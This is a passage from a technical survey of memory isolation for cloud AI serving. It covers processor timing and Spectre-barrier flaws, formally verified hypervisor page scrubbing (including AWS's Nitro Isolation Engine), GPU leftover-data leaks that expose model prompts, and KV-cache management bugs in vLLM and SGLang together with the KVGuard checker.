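An older method, unique program execution checking, determines whether a program can obtain a secret it has no permission to read. Fadiheh and colleagues introduced it in *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018). According to Orenes-Vera and colleagues, it detects leaks from memory through the side effects of forbidden operations, but doesn't check for leaks through execution time.

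Newer RTL methods have found timing leaks in small chips. *VeriCHERI* (2024) examined CHERIoT Ibex, a version of the Ibex processor with extra memory protection, and found that an attacker could learn two bits about any protected address by measuring execution time. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) found an attack on a microcontroller that reveals information about another task's memory accesses. The attack needs neither traces in a cache nor access to a hardware timer.

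### Flush failures in commercial processors

Intel and AMD processors have an operation, the indirect branch predictor barrier, that clears part of the branch predictor. An indirect branch is a jump whose destination comes from a register or from memory. The processor predicts the destination from earlier jumps and starts executing instructions there before it has confirmed the prediction. In some Spectre attacks, one program influences these predictions so that another briefly executes the wrong instructions and leaves a trace of its secrets in a cache. The barrier should prevent this by invalidating all earlier predictions.

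Wikner and Razavi (2025), in *Breaking the Barrier*, showed that attacks could still work after the barrier, a result they had made public in October 2024. On the affected Intel processors, the barrier failed to clear some predictions for return instructions, which take a program back from a function to its caller. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, attributes this to a bug in the microcode, the updatable code inside a processor that carries out complex operations. According to Slashdot's *Spectre Flaws Still Haunt Intel, AMD as Researchers Found Fresh Attack Method*, the bug affected three generations of Core processors and two generations of Xeon server processors.

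Intel had already released corrected microcode in March 2024, as TechSpot reported. AMD treated its case as a software bug because it had published a security notice about the issue in 2022 and expected operating systems and hypervisors to handle it. The researchers prepared a patch for Linux. In 2025, Wiebing and Giuffrida described the flaws as implementation errors that had since received patches.

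TechRadar's *Intel still vulnerable to Spectre data-leak vulnerabilities, researchers say* reports that Intel again released new microcode after a later fault in its protections, which Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi named Branch Prediction Race Conditions. AMD and Arm processors were not affected. Cloud customers can't check for such faults with a tool like AutoCC, because Intel and AMD don't publish the RTL of these processors. A proof about the barrier would also have to cover the microcode, and would need repeating after each update that changed the barrier.

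These commercial processors are also much more complex than CVA6. They execute instructions out of order, as soon as the necessary data is available, and keep more hidden state in more places. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the flush to OpenC910, an open-source out-of-order core. Their version reuses clearing mechanisms the core already has and relies on software for part of the work. They report full protection against timing channels with a performance overhead of 1.0%. Measurements had also found no leak in CVA6's most thorough flush, but AutoCC later found three problems in it. A similar search of OpenC910's RTL would therefore make this result more convincing.

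## Proving that a hypervisor hands over clean memory

Customers of a cloud service take turns using main memory, as they do the processor. A hypervisor divides the memory into pages, often of 4,096 bytes, and assigns them to virtual machines. When a customer shuts down a virtual machine, the hypervisor takes back its pages and later assigns them to other customers. A page of that size can hold 128 encryption keys of 256 bits each, so the hypervisor has to clean every page, and a virtual machine with 64 GiB of memory has 16,777,216 of them.

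### One page and two owners

Suppose virtual machine A stores a prompt in page 7 of the computer's memory. A uses its own addresses, which the processor translates into real ones using a table that the hypervisor controls, called the stage-two translation table. A can reach page 7 only because its table has an entry for that page.

When A shuts down, the hypervisor can clean the page in five steps:

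1. Stop A's virtual processors.
2. Delete the entry for page 7 from A's table, and make every processor core discard its cached copy of that entry.
3. Cut off any device that can write to page 7, and wait for writes already under way to finish.
4. Overwrite the page with zeros.
5. Mark the page as free.

Later, the hypervisor gives page 7 to virtual machine B by adding an entry to B's table. B will find only zeros there if the hypervisor maintains this invariant, a statement that holds in every state the system can reach:

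> If a page is free, then every byte in it is 0, and no virtual machine or device can reach it.

The second half protects the first, because the zeros last only as long as nothing can write to the page.

A hypervisor can also leave old data in free pages and overwrite each page during the handover, just before its next owner receives it. The invariant then needs only its second half. B is equally safe, but A's data stays in memory until another virtual machine needs the page, which could take weeks on a half-empty server. The design therefore meets a specification that limits what B can read, but not one that requires erasure when A shuts down.

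Neither version covers copies outside main memory. On Amazon's cheaper "burstable" virtual machines, the hypervisor may swap pages out of physical memory, according to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. A specification for such a system would have to cover the swapped-out copies.

### How a wiped page can still leak

A network card or GPU can read and write memory directly, a method called DMA. Linaro, which develops software for Arm processors, explains that DMA bypasses the processor's address translation. A separate unit, the SMMU, therefore has to check what devices access.

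Suppose A has told its network card to put the next packet in page 7, and the hypervisor skips step 3. The hypervisor wipes the page and marks it as free. A packet for A then arrives, and the card writes it over the zeros, so B receives a page that contains A's packet. Step 3 includes a wait because changing the SMMU's settings before the wipe may not be enough, since a write that has already passed the SMMU's check can still be on its way to memory.

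Old address translations can cause a similar leak. Each core keeps recent translations in its TLB, and deleting an entry from the table in memory doesn't delete these copies. A virtual machine may return some of its memory while it is still running. If the hypervisor then takes page 7 from A without clearing the TLBs, A can keep using the page. It can write a secret there after the wipe and read whatever B stores there later.

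Shutting A down doesn't always remove this danger. Processors label each TLB entry with its virtual machine's number, and hypervisors reuse these numbers because the supply is limited. If a new virtual machine C receives A's old number while A's entries remain, C can reach page 7 through them.

In both cases the routine that overwrites the page works correctly, so a proof that it writes 4,096 zeros would still be valid. The model exposes these faults only if it includes devices that write to memory on their own and TLBs that hold old entries. If memory in the model changes only when a processor uses the current table, a proof assistant will accept a proof of the invariant even for a hypervisor that skips step 3.

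### From one step to every sequence

MIT's lecture notes on isolation define noninterference as requiring an attacker to end in the same state as if the victim had never run. Taken literally, this rules out any system where the attacker can notice that the victim has used up the server's spare memory. A proof can avoid this by treating the decisions about who gets which page as inputs and keeping them the same in the runs with and without the victim. The theorem then doesn't cover leaks through those decisions.

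Virtual machines can call the hypervisor in any order and for as long as they run. With 30 kinds of call, there are about 590 trillion sequences of ten calls, not counting differences in their arguments. A proof covers all of them by examining one step at a time.

*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes this method for simple memory separation. Researchers wrote C models of two hypervisors, Xen and ShadowVisor, and used an automatic tool to check that the initial state keeps guests out of the hypervisor's protected memory and that any command that starts with this separation in place preserves it. Each command starts in the state where the previous one ended, so separation holds after any number of commands.

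A noninterference proof applies the same induction to pairs of runs. Suppose page 7 contains A's secret, which is 0 in one run and 1 in the other. B's view consists of its own registers and pages, and it is the same in both runs because page 7 belongs to A. The proof has to show that B's view is still the same in both runs after each operation.

The handover is the difficult operation because it adds page 7 to B's view. If the page still contains the secret, the two views differ and the proof fails. The views still match if the invariant holds, because the page then contains zeros in both runs. The researchers therefore prove the invariant first and use it in the proof about the handover.

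A's secret can also determine which calls A makes. For example, A might make a call to start another virtual processor in one run and make no call in the other. The proof therefore also has to show that A's own operations leave B's view unchanged.

The theorem covers only sequences in which every operation has a proof. For example, an unverified hypervisor call that attaches a device to a virtual machine could leave a free page within the device's reach. That would break the invariant, and the proofs about later steps would no longer apply because they assume it.

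### Earlier proofs about reused memory

Some verified systems let a page change owners. Others fix the owner in advance, as seL4 does, at least in its information-flow proof. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) notes that researchers first verified seL4 by refinement, showing in Isabelle/HOL that its code does only what a more abstract specification allows. Murray and colleagues (2013) then proved that the kernel prevents information from flowing between partitions except where the policy permits it. To do this, they had to make the specification deterministic, which rules out leaks like the one in Buckley and colleagues' random-number example.

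seL4 clears memory before turning it into new kernel objects. But the information-flow theorem assigns each address permanently to one partition, so it doesn't cover a page that passes from customer A to customer B. It also assumes that no untrusted device uses DMA.

Komodo, which Ferraiuolo and colleagues presented in 2017, is a small monitor for Arm processors that runs enclaves, programs whose memory even the operating system cannot read. It lets memory pages change owners. The researchers proved that an enclave's contents don't affect what the operating system or another enclave can observe, apart from a few permitted releases of information. When an enclave receives a data page, Komodo overwrites whatever the previous enclave left there, either with zeros or with initial content that the operating system supplies.

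*Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents SeKVM, a modified version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Verifying all of Linux would be impractical, so the researchers moved the code that protects virtual machines into a small core and verified the core. This core wipes a terminated virtual machine's pages before returning them to Linux.

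SeKVM's machine model is unusually detailed. It includes several processors, TLBs with labelled entries, and caches that software can bypass. After a wipe, the zeros may still be in the cache while the old data remains in main memory, where a program that bypasses the cache can read it. With this model, the proof can fail if a hypervisor doesn't discard old TLB translations or write the zeros back to main memory.

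Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base. It divides physical memory into separate address spaces, as WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture* explains. A table controlled by the lowest layer of firmware records which space each page, or granule, belongs to. The hypervisor still chooses which granules to give to a protected virtual machine, called a realm, but it can't read them afterwards. The SMMU checks the same table, so a device outside the realms can't write to their memory.

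However, all realms share one address space, so this table doesn't separate realm A from realm B. Another piece of firmware separates them with translation tables. Arm's specification requires this firmware to wipe a granule's earlier content before the granule is reused, but it can do so either when the granule is freed or just before its next use. In *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (2022), engineers from Arm and some of the SeKVM researchers verified an early version of this firmware, proving that it protects realms' data even when a hostile hypervisor controls how granules are moved.

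### Why Amazon split the Nitro hypervisor

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 on all virtual machines running on its Graviton5 processor. Customers don't have to switch it on. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes the engine as the critical component of the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud.

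The older Nitro Hypervisor, in use since 2017, enforces isolation but also contains device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features. Its developers didn't design it for verification, and this extra code would make a proof much harder. AWS therefore moved the isolation code into a separation kernel. John Rushby introduced the term in 1981 for a minimal component that keeps parts of a system apart but doesn't decide how to divide resources.

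The Nitro Hypervisor still creates virtual machines, schedules them and chooses their memory. But it now runs with fewer privileges and must send the engine a request for any operation that touches a virtual machine's state. The engine sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the stage-two translation tables (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). It checks each request before carrying it out.

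In the page example, the hypervisor would choose page 7 for B, and the engine would make sure that B receives it clean. If a faulty or compromised hypervisor never shut A down, A's data would stay in memory, but it would not reach B because the engine controls the only table that could give B access to it.

### The Rust subset and the proofs

AWS wrote the engine in μRust, a restricted version of the Rust programming language. Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors, but this doesn't prove isolation. Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024), who verified a security module for AMD's confidential virtual machines, point out that writing code in Rust doesn't guarantee it is correct. For example, a routine can follow all of Rust's memory rules and still fail to wipe a page.

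The subset leaves out features such as traits and dynamic dispatch, which can make it hard to tell from the source which function a call will run. The researchers defined the meaning of every remaining construct in Isabelle/HOL, so they could reason about μRust programs as mathematical objects.

Each function has a contract that describes the system's state before and after a call. For example, a virtual processor may ask the engine to switch on a processor and name itself as the target. It must already be on to make the request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else unchanged. Requiring everything else to stay unchanged also rules out accidental changes to other customers' pages.

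To prove a contract, the researchers work backwards from the desired result to calculate the weakest condition under which the code achieves it. They then show that the contract's starting conditions guarantee that condition. For the expression x + y, for example, the condition is that the sum doesn't overflow. The contracts also require every call to finish. Without this requirement, a wiping routine that got stuck halfway through a page would satisfy its contract, because it would never reach the end state the contract describes.

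The researchers prove confidentiality separately, using a simpler specification in which each call to the engine is a single step. A refinement proof connects this specification to the detailed contracts. They prove noninterference for each step, except for flows that the specification permits. Some of these flows are unavoidable. For instance, when a virtual machine sends a request to switch on another of its processors, the hypervisor needs that information to schedule the processor. For integrity, they prove that operations on one virtual machine don't change the private state of another.

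Treating a call as a single step leaves out what other cores do during the call. Graviton5 has 192 cores, so one might be wiping page 7 while another tries to assign it. Locks have to prevent such overlaps. Mulligan reports that AWS verified the engine's locks and barriers with two other tools, Iris and Verus, but doesn't describe a machine-checked link between these proofs and the ones in Isabelle/HOL. The main proof is about 330,000 lines long.

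### What the Nitro proof covers

According to Amazon Science, the confidentiality and integrity theorems establish, for example, that guest memory is scrubbed before reuse. Saidi adds that the verification covers the calls that bring up, run and tear down a virtual machine.

The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. In their 2026 conference abstract, *Nitro Isolation Engine: Formally Verifying a Production Hypervisor*, Chong, Dockins and colleagues list the verified parts: the core calls for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility calls, and some of the code that handles memory faults and other aborts. They planned to add PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller later. They also claim correctness "for all operations", but given their list, this means the operations verified so far. Saidi is more careful and limits the guarantee to sequences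 of events that the verification covers.

The missing part matters a great deal for model serving because accelerators normally connect to a server as PCI devices, as do network cards and fast drives. PCI management would normally include attaching a device to a virtual machine and detaching it at shutdown, and a mistake there could let a device write to a page after the wipe. The unverified code has had other scrutiny, since AWS also tests the engine and applies Kani, a tool that checks Rust code exhaustively up to a set limit. But the published theorems don't rule out a device keeping access to A's old pages, and they don't cover the accelerator's own memory.

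None of AWS's published summaries lists timing among the proved properties. Chong and colleagues call their definition of the observer "expansive", but the contracts that Amazon Science describes cover the system's state before and after a call, not how long the call takes. The engine's white paper sets out the scope and assumptions in detail, and *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes it as open for public review. A customer worried about timing can check the white paper for whether the observer can measure time.

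AWS addresses timing by how it allocates hardware. Most of its virtual machines keep the same processor cores for as long as they run and, except for one older type, never share a core's L1 or L2 cache with another customer. On burstable virtual machines, customers can take turns using a core, and the hypervisor flushes the core's microarchitectural state between customers. Some sizes of virtual machine also share parts of the last-level cache, though not at the same time. AWS doesn't describe the colouring or padding that Buckley and colleagues' theorem about time protection requires. A customer can avoid sharing this cache by choosing a large enough virtual machine or paying for a server that no other customer uses.

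AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System in 2023, before AWS introduced the engine, so its review is not independent evidence about the new proof.

### Two requests in one virtual machine

Suppose a serving engine inside virtual machine A answers Alice and then Bob. It stores Alice's KV cache in page 7, puts the page on its own list of free blocks after replying, and reuses it for Bob. The engine never calls the hypervisor, and page 7 belongs to A throughout. If a bug shows Alice's prompt to Bob, the hypervisor's theorem still holds, because the theorem treats both users' data as A's.

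*NanoZone* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limitation in Arm CCA. CCA isolates whole virtual machines, so it doesn't stop bugs like Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let outsiders read parts of a web server's memory that could include other users' passwords. The paper adds that isolating each process still doesn't stop attacks that spread within one process. A serving engine often handles many users' requests in the same process.

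An operator could extend the hypervisor's guarantee to individual requests by starting a new virtual machine for each one. Firecracker, AWS's system for small virtual machines, can start application code in as little as 125 milliseconds and adds as little as 5 MiB of memory per virtual machine. This approach could suit a short program that a model calls as a tool. If the virtual machine ran the language model itself, it would have to load the model's weights for each request and could not batch requests from different users. An operator who wants to keep batching needs a separate proof about the serving engine.

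## What is known about clearing AI accelerators

Amazon's theorems about the Nitro Isolation Engine don't cover the memory inside an accelerator, where a model server keeps its KV cache. The accelerator is usually a GPU, and GPUs long gave weaker guarantees about leftover data than operating systems did. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) explains that GPUs of the time did not guarantee newly allocated memory would read as zeros. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) still described data that stayed in GPU memory after the program that wrote it had ended.

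### Four kinds of memory

A GPU runs short programs called kernels, which are unrelated to operating-system kernels. A language model needs at least one for each layer. The GPU divides a kernel into many threads and spreads groups of them over its compute units. Each thread has its own registers, and the threads in a group share local memory, a small, fast store on the chip for numbers they use repeatedly. All compute units can reach the much larger high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and caches hold recently used parts of it.

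| Memory | What it holds on a model server | Who can clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | The numbers each thread is working on | Firmware, when it assigns registers to a new kernel; on some GPUs, the program itself |
| Local memory | Pieces of weights and intermediate results | The driver, between kernels, or the program before its kernel ends |
| Caches | Copies of recently used HBM data | The hardware, when the driver orders a flush |
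| HBM | Model weights and the KV cache | The driver, when a process gives memory back; the serving engine, while the process keeps it |

No common standard assigns responsibility for clearing AI accelerators, so each vendor decides what to clear and when. Sorensen and Khlaaf, who found one of the leaks described below, knew of no unified specification for how GPUs must handle sensitive data and no portable test for simple memory leaks.

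### Data left in local memory

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) tested whether GPUs clear local memory between kernels from different programs. One program filled local memory with a known number. A second program then read local memory without writing to it first, and the researchers checked whether the number appeared. They tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google later reported it on some Imagination devices.

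The size of the leak depends on how much local memory the GPU has. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KiB of local memory each, so a single kernel can leave behind about 5.5 MB. The researchers used the open-source engine llama.cpp to run a language model with 7 billion parameters and about 33 layers on this GPU. If each layer leaves 5.5 MB, one query leaks about 181 MB.

Most of this data consists of fragments of weights and intermediate results, but the input to the model's last layer is only 4 KB, so all of it can fit in local memory. The model was public, so the researchers already had its weights and could calculate the reply from that input. The recovered text had some missing, repeated and wrong words but was easy to follow. However, the researchers had replaced llama.cpp's routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector, because the original kept only partial results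 in local memory. They believe a more complex calculation would also work against the original routine, but didn't demonstrate this.

Mesa, an open-source driver for AMD GPUs, wipes local memory after a kernel finishes, but uses a second kernel to do it. Another program's kernel can run between the two and read the data before the wipe. Even a valid proof that the second kernel overwrites all of local memory wouldn't prevent this leak. To prevent it, the GPU has to treat the computation and the wipe as one indivisible step.

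Programmers can also add instructions that zero local memory at the end of every kernel. The compiler may remove these writes as dead stores, as it does with code that wipes passwords from memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf note that kernels are often inside optimised libraries, so application developers may not know which ones use local memory.

By 1 February 2024, Apple had confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked when the researchers retested it that January. Qualcomm had corrected the firmware of some devices, and Imagination had released a fix. AMD had confirmed that its devices remained affected and was still investigating what to do. NVIDIA and Arm had stated that their devices were not affected. The vulnerability note from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, also records that the tests found no leak on NVIDIA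 devices.

The attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. Sorensen and Khlaaf considered many cloud services safe because providers usually give each customer a whole GPU or a fixed part of one, but they had no conclusive evidence.

### Data left in registers

Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024), in *Whispering Pixels*, found a similar leak in registers. On the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs they tested, registers kept their values after a kernel ended, and the next kernel could read them. On a consumer NVIDIA card, the RTX 2070, a later kernel could obtain only values that an earlier one had recently written to memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf's test had found no leak from local memory on a different consumer NVIDIA card, so a clean result for one kind of memory is poor evidence about another.

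The researchers used the NVIDIA card to recover text processed by GPT-2, a small language model. GPT-2 begins by converting each token and its position into a vector. With 50,257 possible tokens and 1,024 possible positions, there are 51,463,168 possible vectors, and anyone who has the model can calculate them all. The researchers matched leftover values against these vectors and report that they recovered every token correctly, at 22.5 seconds per token. They argue that model size makes no difference, because all language models begin with a step of this kind. But they tested only GPT-2, and not on a data-centre GPU.

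They also wrote two cooperating programs to measure how fast the registers can leak data. The programs transferred up to 240.7 million bits a second on the NVIDIA card. At that rate, copying the 1 GiB KV cache of an 8,192-token request to Llama 3.1-8B would take about 36 seconds.

Programs can't always fix this problem themselves. On the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, a kernel can zero its registers before it ends, but Pustelnik and colleagues state that this doesn't work on NVIDIA's. The simplest fix is for the firmware to clear registers whenever it assigns them to a new kernel. Only the vendor can make this change, because GPUs normally accept only firmware signed by the vendor. By January 2024, Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm had reproduced the leak and told the researchers that they were working on fixes.

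AMD's GPUs were not part of that study, but AMD published a security notice about the same problem, *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*. It describes a new operating mode that clears registers between processes and stops processes from running on the GPU at the same time. AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024 and last revised the notice in February 2026. The supported products include data-centre accelerators such as the MI300X. The mode is off by default because it can slow the GPU down, so customers can't assume that a provider uses it. The notice doesn't address local memory.

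### NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode

NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode meant to protect data from the cloud provider as well as from other customers. The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined the mode on an H100. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed between the virtual machine and the GPU, and compared the results with NVIDIA's publications and patents.

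The virtual machine encrypts a prompt before placing it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host computer can read. The GPU copies the ciphertext from there and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way. *PipeLLM* (2024) identifies the encryption method as AES-GCM, which also detects tampering. A hardware firewall stops the host from reading the protected region directly and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues read all 4,194,304 register locations from the host, 7.94% returned a non-zero value with the mode off, and 0.02% with it on. They could not determine what the remaining 1,042 locations do, because NVIDIA doesn't document them.

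The GPU can calculate only on unencrypted data, so its HBM holds prompts and KV entries as plain text. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to read this memory. The main processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory under a temporary key, so destroying the key is enough to clear that memory, but data on the GPU has to be overwritten.

The mode erases data on two occasions. The first is when the driver frees pages of GPU memory. The driver divides that memory into chunks and sends a signed command to overwrite each chunk with zeros. A security processor on the GPU, called SEC2, checks the signature before carrying out each command, so the host can't change which memory SEC2 clears. The last command also makes the hardware flush its caches.

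Gu and colleagues found two weaknesses in this procedure. The commands are signed but not encrypted, so the host can see when the GPU clears memory. The completion signal has no protection, so a malicious host could alter it. A forged signal might lead the driver to reuse memory before the wipe had finished. As long as the GPU belongs to one virtual machine, that memory would go back to the same customer.

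The GPU should also erase data when it resets. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes all session keys and wipes the memory before the rest of the computer can access it. Gu and colleagues took their account of the wipe from these patents and did not observe it on the H100. Deleting the keys also makes any ciphertext left in staging buffers unreadable, if the virtual machine's copies of the keys are gone too. A change to the mode setting takes effect only at the next reset, so an operator can't leave confidential mode without one.

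### What outsiders cannot inspect

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel-mode driver and some attestation tools. The firmware of the GPU's security processors and the part of the driver that launches most computations remain closed-source. Outsiders can therefore watch the driver send a command to clear memory but can't read the code that carries it out. It is also uncertain how work is divided inside the GPU, since an NVIDIA talk and the patents differ on which security processor sets up the confidential mode.

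Attestation doesn't show whether a GPU's state has been cleared. The GPU signs a report containing hashes of its firmware and configuration, and the customer compares them with reference values from NVIDIA. A match shows that the GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA released, but the hashes would still match if that firmware failed to clear a register.

Neither Gu and colleagues nor the two studies of leftover data report a proof that a commercial accelerator's reset clears its state. The methods used on Notary's chip require the full circuit description and the code that runs during the reset, so an outsider could not use them to produce such a proof for an NVIDIA GPU. Gu and colleagues also conclude that the closed, complex design hinders thorough security verification. Researchers can formally check small open designs such as the MAPLE accelerator, where AutoCC found two registers that the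 clean-up operation missed. For a commercial GPU, a customer has to rely on the vendor's description of the reset and on tests.

Gu and colleagues describe wiping pages of GPU memory, not registers or local memory. Pustelnik and colleagues found nothing in the documents then available to suggest that the H100's confidential mode prevented register leaks.

### Several GPUs working together

Large models often run on several GPUs, each holding part of the data for every request. If an operator divides the 1 GiB cache of the Llama 3.1-8B request evenly among eight GPUs, each holds 128 MiB. Resetting or wiping only seven would leave an eighth of the cache in place.

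The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, which pass through separate switch chips. On H100 systems, the multi-GPU confidential mode encrypts traffic to the main processor but not traffic over NVLink. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA presentation that attributes this to performance. Someone who tapped those links or switches could therefore read data that the GPUs' own memory protection is supposed to hide. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the newer Blackwell generation as encrypting NVLink traffic too. Encryption protects data in transit between GPUs, but each GPU must still clear the data it has received.

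### A new customer and a new request

Different events trigger different clearing on a GPU. When a provider moves a GPU from one customer's virtual machine to another's, the provider can reset the whole device. When a process ends, the driver takes back the process's memory and can wipe the pages. When a kernel ends, the GPU may clear registers and local memory, depending on the vendor and the settings.

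The end of a request triggers none of these clearing mechanisms. When a serving engine switches from Alice's request to Bob's, it calls neither the hypervisor nor the GPU driver, so the driver sends no command to wipe Alice's vectors. AMD's register-clearing mode doesn't help either, because both requests run in the same process.

The confidential mode keeps the provider from reading Alice's data. But the engine runs inside the protected area, so a bug in it could give Bob one of her blocks without breaking any of the mode's protections.

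Serving engines often process many users' tokens together to use the GPU efficiently, so one kernel may work on Alice's and Bob's data at the same time. There is then no gap between their requests in which a reset could separate them. Keeping their data separate depends on the kernel's code using the right data for each user.

### What proofs about GPU programs cover

Several formal tools check GPU kernels. GPUVerify proves that a kernel has no data races, which occur when two threads use the same memory location without coordinating and at least one writes to it. Two newer tools date from November 2025. Volta proves that a kernel is equivalent to a reference program, and ProofWright proves memory safety and thread safety for kernels that a language model generated.

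A kernel can satisfy all of these properties and still leave its data in local memory. Suppose four threads add the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2. Each thread copies one number into its own slot in local memory. Once all four slots are full, one thread adds them and writes the total, 10, to HBM. The kernel has no race because the adding thread waits for the others. It is equivalent to a reference program that adds four numbers, and it never accesses memory out of bounds. All of the proofs would succeed, but local memory still holds 3, 1, 4 and 2 when the kernel ends, and another program could read them on a GPU with the LeftoverLocals flaw.

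The proofs can still prevent some leaks. If the programmer forgets the waiting step, the adding thread may read a slot before another thread has filled it. It would then add whatever an earlier kernel had left there, so the total could include part of someone else's data. A proof of race freedom excludes this mistake. An equivalence proof can also exclude it, if it covers any initial contents of local memory and any order of the threads. Such a proof shows that old data doesn't affect this kernel's result, much as output determinism does for a chip. It doesn't limit what an attacker's kernel can read afterwards.

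Memory safety also doesn't stop a serving engine's kernel from reading another user's data. A memory-safe kernel stays within the memory allocated to it, but the engine keeps all users' KV caches in one buffer, so a kernel that reads Alice's block while answering Bob is still inside that buffer. To exclude this error, the specification has to state which blocks belong to which request. Qin and colleagues' proofs about kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs, support a claim about the engine's answers and don't establish erasure either.

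An erasure theorem for a kernel, like the one for Jasmin, could guarantee that every register and local-memory location the kernel used holds zero when it ends. As with Jasmin, the proof would have to cover the compiled code. Sorensen and Khlaaf note that GPU software often doesn't store that code as a separate file, and that few tools can analyse it. On NVIDIA's GPUs, where a kernel can't prevent the register leak by zeroing its own registers, the proof would also need a model of the hardware that retains the values.

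## Proving that earlier requests do not change later answers

A serving engine can't reset between the requests in a batch, so its code has to ensure that one request doesn't change the answer to another. This can fail if a bookkeeping bug gives a request the wrong vectors, or if the GPU rounds a request's numbers differently because of the other requests in the batch.

### Bugs in the KV cache

Cheong and colleagues searched the patch histories of vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving engine, and collected 29 bugs in how the engines manage KV cache blocks. Seven were in vLLM and 22 in SGLang. Their checking tool, KVGuard, then found eight more, three of them in vLLM.

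| Type of bug | What the engine does wrong | Past bugs | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised read | Reads an entry that nothing has filled since the block's last assignment | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong or stale mapping | Looks for a request's vectors in the wrong block | 8 | 2 |
| Use after free | Uses a block after releasing it | 5 | 2 |
| Permission violation | Lets a request write to a shared block or to another request's block | 3 | 1 |
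| Out-of-bounds access | Uses an index outside the valid range | 3 | 0 |
| Double free | Releases the same block twice | 1 | 0 |
| Stale mapping with uninitialised read | Makes both mistakes at once | 1 | 0 |
| Other | Reuses blocks that a request still holds, or leaves a request waiting forever | 0 | 2 |

One of the SGLang bugs shows how a single wrong reference count can mix two users' prompts. Suppose each block holds two tokens. Alice's prompt begins with "It is", and block 0 holds the vectors for these words. Alice's request and the prefix cache both use this block, so its reference count is 2.

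1. Alice's request ends. The engine should lower the count to 1, because the prefix cache still needs the block. Instead it treats block 0 as private to Alice, sets the count to 0 and marks the block as free.
2. Bob sends the prompt "I see". The engine gives him block 0, and the GPU writes his vectors over Alice's.
3. Carol sends a prompt that begins with "It is". The prefix cache still lists block 0 under these words, so the engine skips the prefill for them and reads Bob's vectors.

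The model now answers Carol as if her prompt had begun with "I see". Every address is valid, so the engine doesn't crash or report an error. Filling block 0 with zeros at the end of Alice's request would not have helped Carol, because the engine wrote Bob's vectors there later.

Users can trigger such failures with ordinary requests. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM and SGLang with automatically generated sequences of overlapping and cancelled requests. In one failure, the model answered a request using stale KV data from another request and confidently gave a wrong value copied from that data.

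### Checking each access while the engine runs

KVGuard keeps a small record for every block. The record lists which requests may read or write the block and which entries have received data since its latest assignment. The engine never gives two requests the same number, so a leftover reference from a finished request can't match the block's new owner. KVGuard uses these records for five checks:

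1. When the engine allocates a block, no request may hold it. When the engine shares a block, some request must already hold it. When the engine frees a block completely, only the request giving it up may hold it.
2. Before a GPU kernel starts, every entry in a request's block table must point to a block that the request may use.
3. The copy of the table that goes to the GPU must match the engine's own table.
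4. When a kernel looks up a block, it must stay within the valid part of that request's row in the table.
5. When a kernel reads or writes an entry, the request must have permission. If the kernel reads, the entry must contain data from the block's current period of use.

In the example, the first check stops the engine when it tries to give block 0 to Bob, so a developer sees the mistake before it affects Carol's request, which didn't cause it. NVIDIA's general memory checker would miss this bug because it treats the whole KV buffer as one valid region.

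Cheong and colleagues replayed each of the 29 past bugs on the faulty and corrected versions of the engine. KVGuard reported every faulty run and none of the corrected ones. In one vLLM bug, dummy rows padding a batch wrote into blocks belonging to live requests. KVGuard counted 276 such accesses per run, and 30 of 64 outputs differed from the corrected version's. Most of the other bugs had no visible effect in the replay, so a test that compared only answers would have missed them.

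On Qwen 2.5 14B, KVGuard's checks increased the time per output token by an average of 3.0% in vLLM and 7.4% in SGLang. The slowdown was much larger on small models, where the GPU has less work to do at each step. With prompts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens on Llama 3.2 1B, the time per token grew by a factor of up to 7.55 in vLLM and 10.84 in SGLang. Cheong and colleagues intend KVGuard mainly for development and testing, and perhaps for checking a small sample of production traffic.

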